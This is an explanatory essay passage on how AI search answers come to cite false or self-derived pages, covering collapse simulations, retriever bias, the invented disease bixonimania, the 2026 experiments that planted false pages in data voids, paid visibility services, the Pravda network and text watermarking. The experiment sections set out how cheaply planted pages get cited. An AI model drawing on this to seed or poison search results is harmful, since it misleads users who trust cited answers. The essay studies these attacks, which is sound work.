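People also copy each other, and did so long before language models. In circular reporting, publications repeat a claim from one another until it returns to where it began and looks like confirmation. In 2008 a 17-year-old student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add a name he had made up, "the Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers and a book from a university press then used the name, and Wikipedia's article came to cite a newspaper in support of it, as Eric Randall reported in the *New Yorker* in 2014. A reader who compared the encyclopedia, the newspapers and the book would have found three kinds of source in agreement, although all of them relied on the student's edit.

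Writers copied each other before AI, but machine writing makes the problem bigger. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, acknowledge that writers who rely on the same top Google results cause a similar loss of variety, but note that copying costs much less with AI. Copying by AI is also harder to notice, because a person who copies in a hurry often leaves the original wording or the credit line in place, whereas a model can turn one claim into ten articles that have almost no sentences in common.

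Druck and Smith also describe a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article about them in his own words. An AI-text detector should correctly classify the article as human, but ChatGPT chose the films. When we judge whether sources are independent, this article belongs with the machine-written ones, unlike the pharmacist's leaflet.

On balance, the objection is right about any single page whose sources a reader can trace. It is much weaker when a reader treats agreement among several pages as evidence, because the strength of that evidence depends on where the pages got their claims, and machine writing makes that very hard to see.

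### When a model reads its own answers

Dependence is most extreme when a model cites articles written from its own earlier answers. Druck and Smith of Graphite simulated this with 1,019 questions, mostly the comparison and general questions from Graphite's count of ChatGPT's sources.

Each simulation began with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. A model answered the question ten times from those pages. The researchers then had the model expand one or more of its answers into an online article without changing the substance, put the results among the sources, and asked again. They repeated this in three ways:

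| Design | What changes in each round | Rounds | Comparison questions collapsed at the end | General questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Articles made from the previous round's answers replace every source | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | One such article replaces one original source | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One such article joins a pool that keeps the originals, and a search picks ten passages from the pool | 30 | 77% | 75% |

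These figures are for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison questions and 57 general ones. A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. A general question counted as collapsed when another model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases.

Across all 1,528 simulations, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse. About 8% already met the definition of collapse in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles, so the articles account for somewhat less than the full 79.6%. The articles still had a large effect. Answers did not collapse in a control run without them, and in the Replace One design the share of collapsed comparison questions rose from 3% to 23% after a single article.

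The model's answers could agree at the end of a simulation without being right. Druck and Smith ran a simulation nine times with a question about the best streamers on Twitch, the video site, and each run ended with a different set of names. In one run, a streamer who had appeared in half of the first answers appeared in all of the final ones, while another who had appeared often at first was gone. If someone asked the question ten times at the end of a run and got the same list each time, the repetition would not be evidence that the list was right.

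### Why this doesn't show that live search is collapsing

The simulations show that answers can collapse if a model keeps reading articles based on its own answers to the same question. Druck and Smith say they have not proved that this happens on the web.

Replace All and Replace One put the model's articles directly into its input. On the web, somebody would have to publish each article, and a search engine would have to rank it above everything else on the subject. The Search design is more realistic because the articles have to compete for a place, but they compete with very few others, and no new human-written pages join the pool. For a question that began with ten sources, the model's articles would outnumber the originals from the twelfth round onward. AI companies may already remove near-duplicates from their results, which the simulations did not do.

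GPTZero classified about 40% of the original sources for the comparison questions in the Replace One design as machine-written, yet only about 3% of those questions had collapsed before the researchers added anything. Ordinary machine-written pages, which come from many models and publishers, had evidently not made the answers identical. Druck and Smith didn't test whether adding more such pages would eventually do so.

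Their results are best read as a warning about narrow questions that few people publish on. If a shop asked a model "What is the best velmora root supplement?" and posted the answer as an article, that would be fairly close to the Search design.

### Do models favour their own writing?

The speed of the collapse suggests that the models gave their own articles extra weight, as do the citation rates. In the second round of the Replace One simulations, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers, 9.4% of the original sources that GPTZero classified as machine-written, and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every source on eight aspects of quality, such as relevance and directness. After they adjusted for these scores, basing an article on the model's own answer still raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points, while ordinary machine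 authorship had no effect.

Druck and Smith suggest that the models are biased towards their own articles, but a simpler possible explanation is that these articles were unusually convenient to cite, whoever wrote them. Each was a digest of the other sources, expanded from an answer to the exact question. A score from 1 to 5 may not fully capture that convenience. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of style from the effect of content, and they didn't test whether one model over-cites another model's articles.

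Another experiment separates the two better. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Each model had also written one set of the descriptions, so Żatuchin (*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, 2026) could test whether a model favoured its own text more than the other models favoured it. The average difference was 1.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a real difference of five points.

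The five models shared a general preference for machine-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares a business interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

Żatuchin ran the same test on an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models did appear to favour their own text, and text by related models almost as much. The difference is that each model in that experiment had written its passages from memory, so they also agreed with the answers it would have given anyway. The same is true of Druck and Smith's articles. It seems plausible that a model favours text that agrees with its own answer, rather than text in its own style, though nobody has tested this on current models. That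 preference would do more damage to citations, because the system would tend to choose pages that share its errors.

Models may favor their own text less when they judge it as an answer to a factual question. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate passages written by people and by both models. Asked about a passage's quality, both models rated their own text above human text, even when their own contained a false answer. Asked how suitable a passage was for answering a particular question, GPT-3.5 no longer preferred its own text and rated true human passages above its own false ones. Llama 2 still preferred its own text, and on one of the two sets of questions its preference for its own false passages grew stronger. The title is therefore too optimistic about Llama 2, and both models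 are very old by 2026 standards.

### Does the search step favour machine-written pages?

A search tool has to retrieve pages before a model can prefer one to another. Keyword search looks for words that the question and the page share. Many AI systems use neural retrievers as well or instead. These turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how closely their lists match the question's.

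Dai, Zhou and colleagues found that neural retrievers tended to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this effect source bias (*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, 2023). Keyword methods have no such consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

Later work has confirmed the effect in the retrievers where researchers first found it, but disputes that it is inherent to neural retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that every retriever in the part of the original study they reproduced had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. They therefore tested retrievers before and after that training, using two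 collections in which Llama 2 had rewritten every human passage. Each number in the table is the difference between the scores for human and machine-written passages, as a percentage of their average. It is positive if human passages came first more often and negative if machine-written passages did.

| Retriever | Scientific claims, before | Scientific claims, after | Google questions, before | Google questions, after |
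|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |

Before the training, the four results showed no common preference, but afterwards all four favoured machine-written text. On the scientific claims, E5 already had an extreme preference for machine-written text and the training reduced it, so Xion and Nejdl aren't quite right to describe the training as a consistent shift in that direction.

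Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached much the same conclusion from a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance judgments favoured machine-written text on every collection, although some differences were not statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences, and one of them strongly favoured human text on most collections.

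The cause is less settled. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds predictable. Xion and Nejdl tested this with a measure of perplexity taken from the retrievers and found that the measure matched relevance barely better than chance. Huang, Bi and colleagues think predictability is part of a wider pattern. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than other passages, and so does machine-written text, so a retriever that learns to favor those features will also favor machine-written text. Their figures suggest that predictability alone explains very little. Across 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033, which accounts for about a tenth of one percent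 of the variation.

If training causes the bias, better training can reduce it. Huang, Bi and colleagues reduced it both by balancing the training examples and by removing part of the retriever's internal representation. But all these tests used research retrievers, and commercial search engines combine many other signals. Kakimov and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite machine-written documents more often, which is consistent with source bias but can't confirm it.

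The rewritten passages in these experiments kept the meaning of the originals, so preferring them wouldn't necessarily make an answer less accurate. But the link would lead to the rewrite, and readers would have to look for the page by whoever did the original work.

### How an invented disease got into a medical journal

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter out false information. The disease supposedly turns the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review.

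The team made the preprints easy to recognise as fake. *Bixonimania* (2024), the one posted in May, describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and names the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" as the funder of its "work in advanced trickery". Its blue light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and its patients have Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, though the scale runs from I to VI. It also has the features a hurried reader might look for, including randomisation, ethical approval and p-values. Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the word.

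Chatbots repeated the claim within weeks of the first blog post. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. The first preprint did not go online until 26 April, so some of these answers may have relied on the blog posts alone. Some people asked about bixonimania by name, which invites an answer about it, but others asked only about eyelid colour and blue light. It is unclear whether each chatbot found the material by searching or learned it in training.

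In November 2024 the claim reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. One sentence describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites the May preprint. Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them, which seems likely, since even the abstract mentions skin types Q and Z.

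To someone checking whether bixonimania was real, the article would have looked like strong independent support because it had named doctors, a hospital, an ethics approval number and peer review. Those are good reasons to trust its count of patients, which the doctors made themselves, but not its sentence about bixonimania, which came from the preprint. A reader in 2025 could have found blog posts, preprints, a journal article and several chatbots in agreement, but their claims all came from the same team in Gothenburg.

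The case shows how each copy of the claim can make the next one look better supported, whether a person or a model writes it. It isn't evidence that machine-written pages are less accurate, because people invented the disease and cited it.

It also shows how slowly corrections follow. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. *Nature* reported on the experiment a week later, and several AI systems then began to give corrected answers. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, none of whom exist, on 10 April, after 23 months online.

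## How easily can a false page become a cited source?

Bixonimania was a single invented disease, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI answers draw on false pages. Two research teams published larger experiments in October 2026. They put invented claims on the web and counted how often AI search systems picked them up. Planted material appeared in roughly a third of answers in the main test of one experiment and in a follow-up test of the other, but most of the questions were about things no other page mentioned.

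### Data voids

A data void is a search topic with little or no reliable material, so a few pages can fill the results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for ordinary search engines in 2019. One of their examples is the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. People who searched for the town's name before officials had said much found false claims that left-wing groups were responsible. A void can also open when somebody coins a term, as the shop did with velmora root, or when an old term falls out of use.

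A void is often visible on an ordinary results page. Someone who searched for velmora root would see the shop's article, then pages about other plants and perhaps a forum post, but nothing from a hospital, university or encyclopedia. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that an AI answer hides these signs. The system turns whatever it found into a few fluent paragraphs with links. Even a well-documented question often gets only a handful of links, so an answer with one or two doesn't look odd. Opening the shop's article won't help much either, because the page doesn't show that the search found nothing else on the subject.

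### An invented protocol in ten search systems

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai first examined which websites AI search systems cite. They put 120 questions to ten systems: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese ones, including Doubao and DeepSeek. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Some systems relied heavily on a few sites. The 20 most-cited sites received 70.8% of the citations from Baidu's Wenxin, but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek.

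On average, the public could publish on about eight of a system's ten most-cited sites, which included Reddit and YouTube. A familiar site name is therefore no sign that anyone checked the page, although most of the cited pages may not have been posts by the public.

The team then used ChatGPT to draft 27 articles, edited them, and published them on nine sites of this kind. One of the three topics was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented technique that supposedly cut cavitation in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated microgravity. Eight of the ten systems, all except DeepSeek and Qwen, cited an article about it within seven days.

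All the articles followed the same template, and the team asked each system the same questions at the same time each day. Every article contained made-up names and figures. The researchers had checked beforehand that none of these details appeared in the systems' answers or in web searches, so if one later appeared in an answer, it had almost certainly come from the articles.

The table shows the results for all three topics. The third column assumes that the 1,004 answers were split evenly between them.

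| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Share of all answers citing one (approximate) | Share after a system's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol (invented) | 8 of 10 | 39% | 63% |
| A split keyboard (invented) | 3 of 10 | 9% | 36% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers (a real debate) | 3 of 10 | 5% | 19% |

The researchers emphasise the rates in the last column, but these leave out every system that never cited an article and every day before the first citation. The third column better reflects what someone asking during that week would have seen.

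A system can also link to a planted page without repeating its claims. The articles about the fictional keyboard received 31 citations, but only four of the answers given after a system had begun citing them repeated any of the invented details. The articles about the fictional protocol received 129 citations, and 66 such answers repeated invented details. Questions about which keyboard to buy probably bring up plenty of real keyboards, whereas nobody else had written about the protocol. That may explain the difference, but Liu, Hong and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause because the topics and the questions differed in several ways.

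They repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park, and published three articles on each. Of 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted article and 604 (28.8%) repeated an invented detail. The rate for a single topic ranged from 58% for a photography project to zero for a scented storage box, whose name the systems apparently misread. DeepSeek again cited nothing. The team placed these articles on the three sites that had worked best in the first test, so 32.4% is probably higher than someone planting pages would typically achieve.

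Articles on sites that the systems cited less often did much worse. For five little-known travel destinations, the researchers put one article on an often-cited site and a matching one on a site that the systems rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. The best of the other sites needed 20 articles before any system cited one, and a self-hosted blog with 40 articles still had no citations after a week.

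On the eleventh day, the team deleted all 27 articles from the first test, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the protocol four days later. Someone who clicked a citation would then find the page gone, but the answer could still look well sourced to anyone who didn't click.

### One page for each of 56 voids

The experiment at New York University Abu Dhabi used far less material. Guerra and colleagues invented 56 claims about which the web had little or no information and published one page about each. ChatGPT wrote all the pages, which were similar in length and layout. The researchers kept the claims harmless. One, for example, gave a made-up safety reason for painting small aircraft red at the 2026 Singapore Airshow. Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 answers.

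Planted content appeared in 156 of them (31%). The system cited the page in 144 cases, used its content without a link in five, and listed it as a source without using it in seven. Before publishing the pages, the researchers had asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 and related the other six to real concepts, so it was not simply agreeing with every claim.

The site that carried the page mattered most:

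| Where the page was | Pages | Answers with planted content |
|---|---|---|
| An established site | 20 | 56% |
| A new site in Google's index | 21 | 29% |
| A new site that search engines had to find for themselves | 15 | 0% |

These averages combine systems that differed widely. Gemini picked up planted content in 78% of its answers when the page was on an established site and 14% when it was on a new, indexed one. For ChatGPT, the figures were 38% and 43%, so being on an established site gave planted content no advantage.

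Even on the first two kinds of site, eight of the 41 pages never appeared in an answer. One of the eight was on an established site and claimed that governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas. Overall, planted content appeared least often for conspiracy theories, in 19% of answers, and most often for claims attached to recent events, in 49%. All nine answers on one recent event included the planted claim that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search favours new pages and that loaded questions make the systems more cautious, but they didn't test either explanation.

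They also varied some writing features that other researchers had linked to more citations. They detected no effect, but only ten pages lacked those features, so a modest effect is still possible.

Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or expressed doubt. Such warnings appeared in 41% of these answers when the question was sceptical and 16% when it was neutral. But a sceptical tone did little to keep planted content out, since the content appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people presumably ask neutral questions, which makes them less likely to be warned.

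### Well-covered subjects

We can't conclude much from either result about subjects that good pages already cover. When only one page uses a term in the question, the search finds no better page to rank above it. A false page about the side effects of a common drug would have to compete with pages from hospitals, regulators and medical journals.

The Fudan team's question about junior programmers came closest to testing whether competition from existing coverage protects readers. The team's articles appeared in about 5% of answers. Guerra and colleagues tied one of their claims to the heavily reported Epstein files, and planted content appeared in one of nine answers. Both results suggest that competition does protect readers, but each comes from a single topic. A proper test would vary the amount of existing coverage while keeping the topic the same. It would also require planting false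 claims about subjects where people rely on accurate information, such as vaccines, which is hard to justify.

The Abu Dhabi researchers also included the invented term or claim in every question. They assumed that the user had already heard of it, perhaps in a parents' forum or a group chat. Their 31% is the chance that someone who already asks about the planted content will encounter it. Hardly anyone asks about something they have never heard of, so the figure doesn't estimate how many ordinary answers rest on planted pages.

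The experiments may understate the problem, though, because the Abu Dhabi team published only one page per claim. Several pages on different sites could look like independent confirmation, both to the system and to anyone who checked a second link. But the Fudan team avoided health, money and politics, and the Abu Dhabi team avoided medical advice that a reader could act on. AI companies may have stronger safeguards for those subjects, which these experiments didn't test.

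Both teams used ChatGPT to write their pages and had no human-written versions for comparison. The experiments therefore show that machine-written pages are good enough to be cited, but not that machine writing made citation more likely.

### Services that sell visibility in AI answers

Companies now offer to increase a client's presence in AI answers, usually under the name "generative engine optimization". Liu, Hong and colleagues found 13 such companies, eight serving the Chinese market and five the English-language one. Advertised starting prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offered to track what AI systems say about a client and to write or rewrite material. Some of the Chinese companies also offered to post it across many websites (three according to the paper's text, six according to its table). The researchers did not check how well most of these services work.

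They tested one by posing as scientists who wanted attention for a recent publication and paying a Chinese company $14 to promote an imaging technique that does not exist. Within 28 minutes of payment, the company had put 13 posts on five websites, leaving little time to check whether the technique was real. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented terms. The accounts behind the posts had previously published about unrelated businesses, so they would have looked established to anyone who checked only their age. One purchase on one obscure topic can't give a success rate for the industry, but it shows that a customer with no technical skill can buy the whole process very cheaply.

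Promoting a real product this way is ordinary marketing, and the page can be accurate. But people with political aims can use the same services. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026) describes a website that presented itself as a US think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 unsigned "reports" in two days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The pace strongly suggests machine writing. The site is evidence of a serious attempt to influence chatbots, but we can't tell from its word count how often any chatbot cited it.

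### Invented statistics that other sites linked to

A false page becomes harder to recognise once other sites link to it. Metehan Yesilyurt, an AI search consultant, published about 50,000 pages of invented statistics and says other websites later linked to them.

This is plausible because writers often want a figure for a narrow subject that nobody has measured, which leaves a data void. If the account is right, the numbers could spread through circular reporting, as the student's invented name for the coati did.

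The account needs some caution because both Yesilyurt and its publisher, Peec AI, stand to gain if companies believe AI citations are easy to influence and need watching. Yesilyurt advertises his work on how AI systems find and cite pages and says more than 100 brands and startups trust him. Peec AI tracks what ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews cite, according to Slobodan Manic's podcast episode *ChatGPT Shopping Is Scraped Google Shopping*. The result also rests on one person's word, whereas the two university experiments had controls and published their failures. Links from other websites also differ from citations in AI answers.

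### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting false pages for AI systems involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. The sites mostly translate and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. They put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, as cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

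In March 2025, NewsGuard reported an audit of ten chatbots. The audit used 15 false claims spread by a Moscow-based network, according to Shumlianskyi (2025) in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, attributed this to a deliberate strategy, often called "LLM grooming", to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

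In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates and concluded instead that chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly because of data voids. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each one four times per city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions well covered by mainstream media, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers.

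Citation rates varied widely among the systems behind the 8% average. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site, and Grok did so six times. Copilot cited one in 28 of its 80 answers to the narrower questions, or 35%. Most of these answers didn't endorse the false claim, but a link can still make a site look respectable. Across all the systems, 30 answers cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, and only one of those identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

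Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have come from another website, the model's training or a mistake. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers and never cited Pravda. Neither grooming nor a data void is an established explanation for the 17, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the models invented the claims.

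Alyukov and colleagues' figure of 5% doesn't refute NewsGuard's 33.5%, because the two teams tested different chatbots with different questions. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions, relied on obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and didn't separate answers that repeated false claims from answers that debunked them. The first complaint is serious, since outsiders can't repeat the audit. The last seems to conflict with NewsGuard's published breakdown, which counts debunking separately. Alyukov and colleagues' own study was small and entirely in English. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi points to tests by other organisations in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in languages such as Finnish, Danish and Gaelic, where reliable material is scarcer (*AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi 2025).

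The two explanations can both be true, because a data void explains why a system cites a page, while deliberate seeding would explain why somebody published it. In the same article, Sadeghi accepts that chatbots fail mainly where coverage is thin, but argues that propagandists deliberately exploit this. Her best example is Jepp Hansen, who Russian media said was a Danish F-16 instructor killed in a missile strike in January 2025. Denmark's defence command said it had no such instructor. The story attached a false claim to a name with almost nothing else online, much as the Abu Dhabi team did, and several chatbots repeated it. An article on Ridl, a website about Russian politics, also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible.

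Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes nearly everything. This argument is weak because anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some voids without aiming at them. For the same reason, though, Pravda citations can't prove intent. A network built only to reach human readers, or to impress its funders, would be cited in much the same way.

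Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, and little of it is public. NewsGuard relies on a remark by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not that the network's owners built it for that purpose or that it works. As Alyukov and colleagues note, such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. NewsGuard also has a financial interest, because it sells AI companies data for blocking false claims.

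The 2026 experiments make the data-void explanation of Pravda's citations more convincing. If a single page can fill a void, Pravda doesn't need 3.6 million articles to get one claim cited, and the main effect of publishing so many may be to reach many more voids. Publishing more on one subject still seems to help somewhat. The Fudan team compared invented topics with different numbers of articles, and the topic with 20 articles received about five times as many citations as the topic with one. But each number was tested on a different topic, so volume may not explain all of the difference.

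Voids can also close. By November 2025, when a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed them and linked to fact-checkers. One was that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Alyukov and colleagues had already found no Pravda citations for that claim in April, a month after NewsGuard's report. The publicity had probably given the chatbots better sources to cite, although the companies may also have blocked the network's sites. Blocking alone doesn't solve the problem. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories, with links to other propaganda sites.

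## Can a watermark show that a cited page came from a model?

A reader can't tell from the shop's article about velmora root that a language model wrote it, and an AI-text detector can only estimate this from the wording. A watermark could give better evidence. It is a statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's text during generation and that anyone with the right key can test for later. Google was already marking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024. According to Bergmann's *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models will mark their text. OpenAI followed in October with a watermark that developers can switch on.

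### A list of favoured words that keeps changing

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that researchers still use as a baseline. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary often has 50,000 or more of them. At each step it gives every token a score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token. The watermark changes this as follows:

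1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding token, or the last few, to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. That number picks out part of the vocabulary, say 25%, as the favoured list for this position.
3. The software adds a fixed amount to the score of every favoured token, and the model draws the next token as usual.

The list changes with the preceding words, so readers don't keep seeing the same favoured words. The extra score affects the model's choice most where several words would fit. After "Barack", the model will almost certainly write "Obama" whether or not that word is on the list.

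Testing a text doesn't require the model. Someone with the key works out the favoured list for each position and counts how many tokens are on it. Text written without the key should have about 25% by chance. The z-score measures how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (*G* − *γT*) ÷ √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is how many are favoured, and *γ* is the favoured share of the vocabulary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000.

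Suppose a page has 200 tokens, of which 90 are favoured. Chance would give 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. The excess of 40 gives a z-score of about 6.5. If an editor then rewrites half the page, the excess falls by half and the test no longer detects the watermark. On a page four times as long, the watermark would still be easy to detect after the same amount of rewriting.

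| Page | Tokens | Favoured tokens expected by chance | Favoured tokens found | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Half rewritten | 200 | 50 | 70 | 3.3 |
| Longer page, half rewritten | 800 | 200 | 280 | 6.5 |

Length helps because the excess grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

The example assumes that the editor rewrote one continuous half of the page. Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because each token's list depends on the tokens before it. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) shows that if an editor replaces a share *d* of the tokens at random and each list depends on *h* preceding tokens, the share of the excess that survives is (1 − *d*)^(*h* + 1). With one preceding token and half the tokens replaced, a quarter of the excess survives, and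 the z-score of the 200-token page falls to 1.6. With four preceding tokens, about 3% survives. But a company can't just use one preceding token, because outsiders could then work out many of the lists by studying the model's output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested two or three for the simple version of their method.

Watermark detection works very well on unedited text. In one test with passages of about 200 tokens and a favoured share of 25%, 99.4% of the marked passages passed the threshold and none of the human-written ones did.

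### Google's tournament

Favouring some words changes what the model writes and can make it slightly worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which avoids this by changing how the model draws its next token. In a three-round version, the model draws eight candidates from its usual probabilities, possibly with repeats. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine each candidate's score, 0 or 1, for each round. In each round, the candidates are paired and the one with the higher score for that round advances, with ties settled at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. Google's researchers mostly used 30 rounds. To test a page, software averages its tokens' scores over all the rounds. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more.

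A single round with two candidates shows how this can leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a 50% probability each. If the key gives "big" a score of 1 and "large" a score of 0, "big" wins whenever at least one of the two candidates is "big", which happens 75% of the time. Another key may reverse the scores, so that "large" wins 75% of the time. Averaged over all possible keys, each word still has a 50% chance. The mixture of the two words looks ordinary without the key, but someone who has it can see that the higher-scoring word has won too often.

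Dathathri and colleagues call such a scheme non-distortionary. The version they tested is non-distortionary for each individual response, but it makes different responses to the same request somewhat more alike. Other researchers had already published schemes that preserve the model's probabilities on average, including two cited in *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023).

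To find out whether users would notice a watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared the ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within the range expected by chance. These ratings are a crude measure, but a smaller experiment with 3,000 questions also found no difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other aspects of quality. These results are strong evidence that a company can mark text without annoying its users. The live trial didn't measure how often Google could find the mark after people had copied the text to a website and edited it. Google released its watermarking tool as open source that October, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

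### Short and predictable text

A watermark needs the model to have a choice of words. For one round of Google's tournament, Delbianco and colleagues give the chance that the chosen token has a score of 1:

chance = ½ + (1 − *C*) ÷ 4

*C* is the probability that two independent draws from the model would give the same token. With "big" and "large" equally likely, *C* is 0.5 and the chance for marked text is 62.5%, compared with 50% for unmarked text. If the model gives one word a 98% probability and another 2%, *C* is about 0.96 and the chance is 51%, so that word adds almost no evidence. If the average signal per token is halved, a text must be four times as long to give an equally clear result.

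Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their method mostly failed on text with predictable wording. In one case the model had reproduced a published interview with a rugby player word for word, and the z-score was −1.1. In another it had continued a list of ice hockey results in a fixed format, and the z-score was 2.4. When they excluded the quarter of passages with the most predictable wording, the test detected the watermark in all the rest.

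A watermark is of limited use for checking a citation. A reader usually wants to check one sentence, often one with a date, a dose or a quotation, where an accurate model has little choice of words and so little room for a watermark. A test can give some evidence about a long page but very little about that sentence. Dathathri and colleagues also note that larger models and those trained on human feedback tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word, so watermarks could become harder to detect as models improve.

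### How well marks survive editing

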